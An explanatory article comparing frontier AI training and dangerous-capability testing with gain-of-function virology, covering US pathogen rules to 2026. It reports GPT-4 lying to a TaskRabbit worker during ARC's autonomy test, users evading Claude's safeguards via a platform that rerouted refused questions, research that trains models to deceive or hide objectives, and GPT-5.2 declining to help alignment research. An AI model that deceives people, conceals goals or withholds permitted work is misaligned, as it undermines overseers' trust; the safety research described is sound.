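# The comparison of frontier AI research with gain-of-function virology

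## Gain-of-function experiments and the rules made for them

Some AI researchers, investors and campaigners compare developing frontier models (general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable so far) with laboratory experiments that make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Some say that training such a model resembles enhancing a pathogen, and others say this of testing models for dangerous abilities. Many add that the funding pauses, review committees and containment rules that governments devised for virology would work for AI too. The comparison depends on experiments and rules that few people outside biology know well, and the American rules changed a great deal in 2026.

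### Two meanings of one term

Gain-of-function research, in the broadest sense, is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless. For example, a bacterium that makes human insulin has gained a function, and so has a vaccine strain that grows better in eggs.

In policy debates the phrase refers much more narrowly to experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, uses roughly this definition but also includes changes that let an agent infect new hosts. The boundary is still unclear. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the drafters of the 2024 US rules avoided the phrase because it was somewhat vague, and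 used "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" instead.

People who mix the two senses end up disputing different claims. Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, the former head of the US infectious-disease institute, argued for years over whether American money had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan. They disagreed partly about facts and partly about definitions. Fauci relied on the narrow definition that triggered federal review, and Paul on a broader one. Anyone who borrows the term for another field can make the same mistake by showing that something gained an ability and then treating that as proof that it became dangerous.

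CIDRAP explains that scientists do the narrow kind of work to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to develop vaccines and other countermeasures before an outbreak. If a laboratory finds that a few genetic changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, field workers can look for those changes in samples from farms and wild birds, and vaccine makers can start on the strains closest to acquiring them.

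These experiments also carry two dangers. A worker could become infected and carry the enhanced virus out of the building, or someone could use the published results to make a weapon. An accident with an ordinary pathogen usually harms a few people, but an accident with one that spreads easily could harm millions who never agreed to the experiment. Estimates of how likely that is differ enormously. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter rules for more than a decade, has argued that safer methods could answer most of the same questions. If so, the benefit to weigh against the danger is only what the risky experiments add to the safer methods, which is much smaller than the value of pandemic preparation as a whole.

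Laboratories manage the risk of accidents through containment, which has four grades called biosafety levels. BSL-1 is for organisms that do not make healthy adults ill, BSL-2 is for moderately dangerous agents, and BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled. BSL-4 is for the deadliest agents, which often have no vaccine or treatment, and staff there wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets. The level also affects what a laboratory must report. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of biomedical research, has guidelines for work with genetically engineered material, which it summarised in August (NIH, 2026). They require institutions to notify the agency immediately of overt exposures at BSL-2, and of both overt and potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4. The agency wants to replace these guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards.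 It announced a draft in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) and took comments until October 19.

### From the ferret studies to the order of 2025

The modern argument began in 2011 with H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely passes between people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made viruses derived from H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. A US advisory board first asked the journals to hold back the details, then changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012.

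In January 2012, leading influenza scientists announced a voluntary moratorium on this kind of H5N1 work. They planned to pause for sixty days, but the moratorium lasted about a year. Yandell wrote in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they paused to give the community time, and resumed the month before the US government issued new rules in February 2013. A 2012 federal policy already covered dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that is done for good ends but whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own duties for such work.

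In October 2014, after a run of accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty NIH projects, and the agency later exempted roughly half of them. Even at its strictest, the pause was narrow. It covered only federally funded work on three kinds of virus, and officials could exempt work they judged urgent for public health or national security.

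The US pause on funding for some gain-of-function experiments ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A funding agency that received a proposal to create, transfer or use one had to send it to a departmental committee, which weighed the project's risks and benefits and recommended whether it should go ahead. The committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. Scientists may have held back from proposing such work, but the definition was also narrow, covering only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent.

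The Covid virus kills a small share of the people it infects but still caused a global disaster, which made that second condition look odd. A federal advisory board proposed in 2022 that review should no longer depend on a high fatality rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in *The New York Times*. Critics also wanted more openness about how officials reached decisions, and they pointed out that experiments without federal funding could fall outside the rules altogether. Boston University said this was the case for a disputed study of its own, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

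The White House addressed some of this in May 2024 with a policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy increased the number of studies that needed special review, though by less than an earlier proposal would have. Lipsitch gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was in many ways clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

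That policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but in the same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. Other experts, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could curtail low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

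By the summer of 2026 the suspension covered 40 NIH projects, according to a *Science* news story that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Many of these projects differed from the experiments that had alarmed people in 2011. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat with antibiotics. Some of the others involved work only with the antibodies that people produce against a pathogen, not with the pathogen itself.

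### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year after the order. It is dated July 20, and the White House released it on July 28. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, described it as the first explicit prohibition of its kind (Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). The policy bars federal funding outright for a defined category, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, whereas earlier frameworks had added review. It also restricts research abroad under separate provisions.

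A project falls into the barred category if it meets two conditions. The first is that it aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's harmful effects worse, which includes creating "mirror organisms" (microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules);
2. disrupting a helpful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine less effective;
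3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or preventives in medicine or farming, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

The other condition is that the work could have significant negative consequences for society, such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system stops functioning properly, or heavy trade losses in farming. This condition narrows the policy's scope the most. The seven outcomes alone come close to the broad sense of gain of function for anything that can cause disease, since they include any change in host range, whether wider or narrower. They also apply to every biological agent, because the policy no longer names particular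 pathogens. Whether the policy covers an experiment therefore depends heavily on a forecast of social harm. A footnote complicates this forecast, because reviewers are asked to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the harm.

Before applying for federal funds, a principal investigator first decides whether the project is DGOF research or might become it, and attests to the answer in writing. "Might" here means that experts in the field would generally expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

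If a proposed project might involve dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, the investigator and the institution's own review committee do an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application is submitted. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If an agency then considers funding the project, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiment so that no DGOF research takes place, and a plan for doing such research safely would not qualify. This departs from containment thinking, in which a sufficiently secure laboratory can make a dangerous experiment acceptable.

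The papers then go to a single independent review body that serves every federal agency. Its members are to come from fields that include microbiology, biosafety, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. It should send its recommendation to the funding agency within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days under an expedited process for declared emergencies and work critical to national security. In a newspaper article quoted in the *Science* story, Bhattacharya argues for the new body on the grounds that funding agencies will no longer review their own work. The agencies still make the final decision, because the body only makes recommendations. The body also checks scientists' statements that their work raises no concern, called negative attestations, and may randomly audit up to 25% of them each year.

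If a funded project turns out to look like DGOF research, the researcher must stop the work immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules, or knowingly file a false negative attestation, can lose their current federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life-science funds. A researcher's violation may also count as the employer's, which gives universities a strong reason to be cautious.

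These rules all work through federal funding. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research by American entities would take a new statute, and a working group will explore options for privately funded research. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded DGOF work every year. The government only strongly encourages institutions that receive none to adopt similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility later. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

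### What applies now, and how scientists responded

Most of this system depended on steps that agencies still had to take. They had 90 days to set up the review body, until October 26, 2026 according to the *Science* story, and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, until the second half of November. Another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for implementation guidance, which would move the deadline to January 2027. The guidance had not been issued at the end of September, judging by the description of a training webinar, CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention its publication or name any reviewers, though agencies may have acted without press coverage.

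If agencies have not acted, the 2025 suspension still binds researchers in practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that flagged projects stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, and that the suspension lifts only once both the guidance and the review mechanisms exist. Researchers cannot fall back on the 2024 policy, because the new one replaced it along with its predecessors from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

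Scientists gave the policy a mixed reception, and the doubters include people who wanted stricter rules. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, said that the ways officials might implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the *Science* story excerpted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). He had praised the 2024 policy for its specific wording. The new policy keeps much of the executive order's language, so the complaint that the order was vague now applies to the policy.

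Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, was harsher. She thinks the policy is "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also objects, on practical grounds, that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results. The duty to halt and report partly addresses this, since researchers need not foresee everything when they apply. But they can also be penalised for failing to recognise an unexpected DGOF result, which may lead cautious scientists to choose a different topic.

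Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in facilities and training to make the work safe instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and treat illness. Infection-control specialists were also divided in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). One welcomed the emphasis on careful oversight, while another, Brenna Doran, asked what specific gap another committee would fill. Part of the answer is in the record of the 2017 framework, which shows that a review that depends on funders to refer projects may receive hardly any. That record does not explain why the gap called for a prohibition, or why half of the projects paused as a result concerned tuberculosis.

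## The claim that training frontier models is like enhancing a pathogen

The comparison reached a wide public in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. To show that a pause was possible, the institute wrote that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. A footnote gave human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples.

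The letter contains nothing else about virology and no argument that training a model resembles enhancing a virus. Most of the roughly 27,000 people who had signed by early May had no part in choosing the example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups, and the other signatories learned of it only when they were invited to sign.

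Ian Hogarth made a fuller case the following month in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), an essay for the Financial Times. Hogarth had signed the letter and had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. The essay is about superintelligent, or "God-like", systems that would learn without supervision and could transform the world around them. He looked to biology for a regulatory precedent, and proposed treating God-like AI like gain-of-function research and narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which have to pass clinical trials.

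Hogarth illustrated the stricter regime with a thought experiment called The Island. Experts could build God-like AI only inside a highly secure site with no connection to outside networks. Any attempt elsewhere would be illegal, and a system could leave the site for commercial use only once it was provably safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a real precedent for taking the profit motive out of risky research. That summer the British government made him chair of what became its Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of today's AI Security Institute.

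Hogarth's claim is narrower than people often take it to be. He wrote that God-like AI did not exist yet, so his proposal covered attempts to build it. Ordinary AI work fell under the drug regime. But he also wrote that the leading companies were explicitly trying to build artificial general intelligence, which he treated as the starting point for God-like AI. On that view, it is hard to name a frontier training run that would not count as an attempt.

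Angela Rasmussen (2026), a virologist, turned the comparison against AI companies. Her satire *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* retells that year's AI security incidents as if the companies were virology laboratories and their escaped agents were new viruses. "Lab 1" leaks a virus into a competitor's building, then into other countries, and after each leak an imagined member of the public asks why nobody outside the laboratory is in charge. Rasmussen thinks AI companies apply a double standard by portraying virologists as reckless while taking risks that no virologist could legally take. The satire depends on readers accepting that the escape of an AI agent is the same kind of event as the escape of a virus.

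### The argument in steps

Neither Hogarth nor the institute laid the argument out formally. Put together from both texts, it runs roughly like this:

1. Developers deliberately make models more capable, and they cannot fully predict which abilities will result.
2. Some of those abilities could do enormous harm if a model escaped control or someone misused it.
3. The people harmed would include many who never agreed to the risk.
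4. When work has these features, somebody other than the people doing it should give permission before it starts.

Hogarth wrote that large models are unpredictable because developers grow them rather than program them, and because their abilities jump as they get bigger. His example was the American bar exam, where OpenAI's models went from the bottom tenth of results to the top tenth in one generation. As a general claim, this is somewhat too strong, because developers can forecast quite well how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power. They are much worse at forecasting particular skills, which are what matter for this comparison.

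The point about consent is easier to defend. The Future of Life Institute objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and wanted developers to proceed only when confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The argument uses virology only in its last step, as evidence that societies already require permission for this kind of work, so the other three steps could still be true if the comparison fails.

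The claim also rests on an unstated assumption that the danger begins when someone creates the virus or model, not when someone releases it. This is obviously true of an enhanced virus, which can infect a laboratory worker on the day it exists. A trained model is a file of numbers that does nothing until someone runs it, but developers run their models constantly during training, testing and internal work, and thieves could copy the file. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test in July 2026, which suggests that a rule applying only at release would come too late for at least some harms.

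### What virology's record supports

Hogarth wrote that gain-of-function research "is subject to strict international regulation", but it was not in 2023 and is not now. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. No treaty sets rules for enhancing pathogens in ordinary science. The American rules at the time applied only to federally funded research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of risks where the two fields meet, describes the newer American measures as limits on federal support too, and finds that uneven resources and enforcement still hinder harmonisation between countries. Even Rasmussen, who wants readers to know how closely her field is watched, says only that regulation is "sometimes" international.

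The footnote in the pause letter is a little more defensible. Influenza researchers did stop one line of work in 2012, and the US government stopped funding some of it in 2014. But the later pause had ended more than five years before the letter came out. The footnote could accurately have said that some researchers stopped some experiments for a while. Human cloning was a stronger example, because dozens of countries forbid reproductive cloning by law. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute answered a question about whether there was a precedent for such a pause. It cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, and did not mention gain-of-function research.

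American policy has since moved closer to what the footnote implied, with the outright federal funding ban of July 2026. Other countries have not necessarily followed. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models, concluded that "highly concerning gain-of-function research is ongoing" at facilities in countries the company does not serve.

These errors weaken the claim that governments have already managed something like this, but they don't settle whether governments should. "Treat it like gain-of-function research" is also an odd slogan for people who want strict control, because the American rules of 2023 would have placed almost no restrictions on a privately funded AI company.

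### Where the two activities differ

A virologist who proposes an experiment can usually name the virus and the property that might change, so reviewers know what to ask. Training a frontier model improves many abilities at once, and the developer wants nearly all of them. No prominent critic seems to have raised this difference as an objection to Hogarth, though it follows directly from the definitions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, sees the lack of a specific purpose as part of the hazard. In a talk that Hogarth quotes, she called trying to build artificial general intelligence "an inherently unsafe practice" and urged people to build "well-scoped, well-defined systems instead".

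The difference has also shrunk since 2023, because virology's rules have become less specific. The American policy of 2026 lists bad outcomes instead of pathogens. A regulator could write a similar list for models, and developers already test for items that would be on it. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its current ones. An ability that a regulator could list may therefore have appeared between one generation of models and the next.

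The part of the objection that holds up is that blocking a training run sacrifices more than blocking an experiment. When a committee blocks one experiment on ferrets, the world loses one set of results, some of which safer methods might supply. Blocking a training run gives up all the model's benefits. The developer cannot simply leave out the dangerous part, because the knowledge that helps someone design a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge that helps someone defeat one.

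Another difference, which has no well-known advocate, is that an AI company wants the model itself, because the model is its product. Virologists enhance a virus to gain knowledge, and could destroy it afterwards without losing what they learned. More than a billion people now use AI, so its benefits are much larger and more widely spread than those of a ferret study. Exposure is also larger, because a virus gets out of the laboratory only if something goes wrong, but companies release commercial models deliberately.

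Drug regulation offered Hogarth a different precedent, based on products. A company can make a new compound and study it in the laboratory without asking the American drug regulator, which reviews it before human trials and again before sale. This arrangement suits frontier models at least as well as narrow AI if most of their danger comes from release, in which case the comparison with viruses adds little. The comparison is more useful than the drug precedent if much of the danger arises during development. Hogarth's Island and his interest in Cern reflect this second view, since the Island and a Cern-like body would both separate making the system from selling it.

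Pathogens have killed millions of people within living memory, whereas no AI system has caused a catastrophe on anything like that scale. In a statement that Hogarth reports, the Distributed AI Research Institute dismissed existentially dangerous AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

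No pandemic has been confirmed to have begun with a gain-of-function experiment, though the origin of Covid remains disputed. Critics of the experiments reason from natural outbreaks, which show what a transmissible virus can do, and from laboratory accidents, which show that viruses escape. People who worry about AI have less evidence to reason from, because there have been no natural outbreaks of uncontrolled AI. Hogarth treats this ignorance as a reason for caution. He notes that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists could calculate that the bomb was almost certain not to ignite the atmosphere, and that nobody can do the equivalent for a large language model. He is right about that, but the same ignorance would leave a review body with very little evidence to weigh on either side.

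Some of the people most worried about AI would say the comparison is too mild. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was the "number one risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. A capable AI agent might look for weaknesses in its containment and behave well while someone is watching, neither of which a virus can do. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes an expert who made a more modest version of the point about AI used in biology, warning that adding autonomy creates uncertainty that "could be quite dangerous".

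The two differ in more than planning, and a virus has some advantages over a model. It copies itself in any susceptible host, needs no electricity, and can't be switched off, while a frontier model needs expensive chips that belong to somebody. Which would be harder to stop depends heavily on whether a model could obtain computing power and keep it against its owners' wishes. If it could, Legg's ranking looks reasonable and the case for prior permission gets stronger, though containment designed for microbes might not work on a model.

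A more general defence of imperfect comparisons comes from *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work that compares AI with nuclear technology. It finds that authors use the analogy for several purposes that do not depend on similarity, and that differences between the fields can sometimes improve the analysis. This fairly defends using virology to raise questions, such as at what stage permission should be required and who should give it. It gives less support to Hogarth's proposal, which bases a rule on the likeness. Such a rule requires the two activities to be alike in the respects that justify it, above all in being dangerous before release.

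### Whether AI helps people enhance pathogens

Much of the discussion of AI and gain-of-function research in 2026 was about whether AI models help people enhance actual pathogens. The answer does little to settle whether training a model is like enhancing a pathogen. A model could help a virologist greatly without resembling a virus, and a model that knew no biology could still escape control. The two questions overlap in one case. If training gives a model the ability to help enhance pathogens, the developer has added a specific dangerous property, which somewhat weakens the objection that training is too unspecific to compare with an experiment.

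The main new evidence came on September 10, when Anthropic published five cases of scientists using its model Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In all five, people got around Anthropic's restrictions on where Claude is available. The company withheld the names of institutions, countries and techniques, and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. Kaelber (2026) observed in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure fed the debate over whether to slow AI down.

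Two of the cases involved gain-of-function research on viruses. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude and rerouted questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the same project's written work.

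The other case concerned the adaptation of bird flu to mammals. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. Anthropic describes the plan as at a very early stage, yet also cites the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. The second claim is based on data labels, which suggest that the group probably had samples of the virus but fall well short of proving it.

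Claude gave far more help with a project that had the milder aim of weakening a virus. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for a reseller's customer, for research on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity. The filters did not block the request because of the project's aim, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person and so have little to do with the pandemic fears behind the gain-of-function debate.

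The cases are better evidence that scientists want this help than that the help made anything more dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it did not see them as evidence of imminent threats. But Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. A RAND report in August called the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

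In *Regulate or die!*, Mark Honigsbaum (2026), who writes about the history of epidemics, likens the warnings about superintelligence to those about enhanced viruses and asks whether both are overblown. He declines to judge the warnings about AI. On biology, he argues that turning a virus design into a weapon would also require a high-security laboratory and people willing to do risky experiments. He attributes the five cases to an open letter by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though the details are in the company's report.

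The scientists Honigsbaum quotes were mostly unimpressed. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect on biosecurity risk "modest" for now. Rasmussen accused AI companies of promoting "imaginary bioweapons" to distract from the safety of their products. Kristian Andersen, an evolutionary biologist at Scripps Research, said many of the examples were "just basic research" with scary-sounding names.

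Andersen has a point about terminology. Anthropic defines gain-of-function research broadly, then applies the term to a case that matters only because it fits the narrow definition. The chikungunya and bird flu projects do fit the narrow definition, so the label is not wrong there, but it does not establish the researchers' intent. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats somewhere, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". He added that researchers might hide their identity to keep a weapons programme secret, or simply to get the best tools for their careers. Anthropic does not really dispute this. It could not tell whether the work was legitimate, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*,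 and chose caution because missing a malicious project could do so much harm.

Andersen's deeper complaint, which he made to Science in remarks that Honigsbaum quotes, is that companies like Anthropic can judge a kind of research to be dangerous and "then they can just shut it down". The chikungunya case suggests that they cannot, at least so far, because the research continued after Anthropic closed accounts. Still, if scientists come to depend on these models, refusals will hinder them more, and they have no public body to appeal to. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases. But he pointed out, as Gounder reports, that the company's efforts were voluntary and that no American policy requires anyone to evaluate frontier models for biological risks. Under this voluntary system, the chikungunya researchers'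 platform passed the questions that Claude refused to another company's model. Anthropic has not disclosed which model that was or whether it answered.

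## The claim that testing for dangerous abilities is itself gain-of-function research

Some people worry that some tests of frontier models add to the danger, while those who want the models tested for biological risks assume that testing makes the world safer. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer systems or copy itself to new machines, and the surest way to find out is to help the model try. Virologists face a similar problem when they enhance a virus to learn what it might become.

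### Abilities that nobody wants

In 2022 a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* The user applied "capabilities" to things people want AI systems to do, such as recognising a cat or curing cancer, and "gain of function" to things that "no sane person wants them to do". The example of the latter was a model detecting whether it is in real use, which could let it behave well only in tests. The user acknowledged that there is no sharp line between the two.

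The user then asked how anyone could test safety methods if nobody may build dangerous models. Without experiments, researchers would have to get everything important right the first time it mattered. Suppose some set of abilities would let a model disempower humanity. Testing a tool that detects those abilities requires a model that has them, and giving a model even some of them looks like gain-of-function research.

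One reply said that biologists reserve the term for a few specific functions, so AI researchers would first have to name the functions they consider dangerous. It suggested, for example, that nobody should train a general-purpose model to find unknown software flaws. Another reply called all technology gain-of-function research on matter and said only the danger of the gained function counts.

Naming the functions works better than asking what sane people want. Many sane people want a model that finds software flaws, because defenders can use it to fix them, and OpenAI now gives vetted defenders special access to do so. Because the ability is both wanted and dangerous, it can't be sorted into just one of the user's two categories.

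### The test of GPT-4

The question became practical in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and disclosed that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had tested whether the model could survive on its own. This meant acquiring money, copying itself to new servers and resisting shutdown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the tasks included phishing a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

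ARC told the model that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. It also gave the model a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. A researcher supervised every step. In the phishing task, the targets were volunteers or ARC staff playing a part, and researchers sometimes pretended that an illegal step had succeeded to see what the model would do next. They also corrected some of its mistakes to learn how far it was from succeeding.

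ARC found the model ineffective at the task as a whole. The result was preliminary because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a task) and did not have access to the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in some relevant ways.

The episode people remember involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. A TaskRabbit worker asked the model whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone. The model apparently came up with the lie itself.

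Commenters on LessWrong objected that ARC had not used isolated machines. The model's code ran on a cloud server, and the TaskRabbit worker did not know that an AI was writing the messages. One critic compared the test to spraying a new strain of Ebola around an airport to see whether a pandemic followed. The critic thought GPT-4 was harmless, but feared that the same test on a dangerous model would cause the kind of disaster it was meant to check for.

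A defender of ARC answered that the test was equivalent to work in a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest grade of biological containment, because an ARC employee relayed every message to the worker and could have withheld any of them. The critic pointed again to the cloud servers and the unwitting worker. The defender replied that the comparison was relative, since thousands of less careful people had already been talking to GPT-4, and some at OpenAI had access to the model file, which ARC never had. The defender therefore likened starting the test to moving a virus from a wet market to a BSL-4 laboratory.

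The defender was probably right about the risk, but the label was wrong. Biosafety levels are fixed standards, so a laboratory does not reach the highest level by being safer than a market. The critic also had a good point about the employee who relays messages, who can stop a harmful one only by recognising it. A much cleverer model might write harmful messages that look innocent.

Christiano accepted that ARC was doing "gain-of-function-like research" and needed to handle the risk carefully, more so as models improved and if ARC began fine-tuning them. But he thought deploying GPT-4 was much more likely to lead to an AI takeover than this test was, and training GPT-5 more likely still. He also thought people were in more danger of underestimating models than of causing an accident while testing them.

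This argument depends on how much the experiment adds to risks that exist anyway. Critics of virus research reason the same way but reach the opposite conclusion, because a new strain of flu might never exist unless a laboratory makes it. OpenAI, by contrast, was going to release GPT-4 within weeks unless ARC found something alarming. This difference supports the testers' case only while they use models that other people will run anyway, and handle them at least as carefully as those people would.

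Another commenter listed dangers that future tests would bring:

- passing a dangerous model as safe;
- choosing measures that give people too little time to react once a model fails;
- raising so many false alarms that nobody believes the real one;
- developing methods for making models scarier that are too powerful, given the chance of a leak;
- developing methods so weak that a malicious group could easily go much further;
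- failing to commit in advance to stopping when models become too dangerous to enhance.

Most of these are ways a test can mislead people. Only the leaked methods and the lack of a commitment to stop closely resemble the worries about virology.

### From prompting a model to training it to deceive

How well the comparison fits depends on what the testers do to the model. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Beth Barnes described a wide range of methods. Barnes led ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent evaluator METR.

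Prompting, or giving the model instructions, is the mildest method because it leaves the model unchanged and anyone with access could write the same prompt. Adding tools such as a web browser gives the model access to more. Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Barnes wanted to use it because developers train models to refuse some tasks or deny that they can do them, so prompting alone may understate what a model can do. Fine-tuning can bring out an existing ability or create a new one, and testers may find it hard to tell which it did.

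In the most extreme cases, researchers deliberately train a harmful trait into a model. Barnes proposed training a model to be deceptive in its hidden reasoning while sounding kind in its visible reasoning, then asking an AI laboratory to make the model nice using only the visible reasoning. If the deception survived, nobody should trust the laboratory's method. Researchers call such a model a model organism of misalignment, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) defines model organisms as "intentionally misaligned AI systems for safety research".

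When the interviewer said that this work makes models more dangerous, Barnes agreed. Her team was setting up a safety oversight board that would have to hear the case for an experiment before it began. She also suggested harmless substitutes, such as training a model to make snide comments in its hidden reasoning, which would test the laboratory's method equally well without creating a dangerous, deceptive model.

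Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases in the automated systems that score models during training. One supposed bias was giving recipes higher scores if they included chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so, and it also began exploiting others that had appeared only in the documents. Four teams investigated the model without being told about its hidden objective. Three uncovered it, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

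The researchers had deliberately added concealment, so in the broad sense this was gain of function. But a model that secretly adds chocolate to recipes is harmless. The comparison is strong when researchers add a harmful trait to a model that is capable enough to act on it and has some way to reach the outside world. Such an experiment would closely resemble the ferret studies, and the researchers would owe the public a similar justification.

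Commenters on LessWrong have disagreed about how much of this work comes near that point. One said that trying to make a model more capable at a particular bad thing was "a pretty central example" of gain-of-function research. Another, replying to a similar worry, said that many such experiments carry no risk of a leak. The matter is also unsettled in a test question about what a model should do if researchers want its help making other models more effectively misaligned. The preferred answer is to help. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to withhold its ideas, and *Alignment Pretraining*, the paper that includes the question, concedes that this answer was arguably just as good.

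### The Hugging Face break-in

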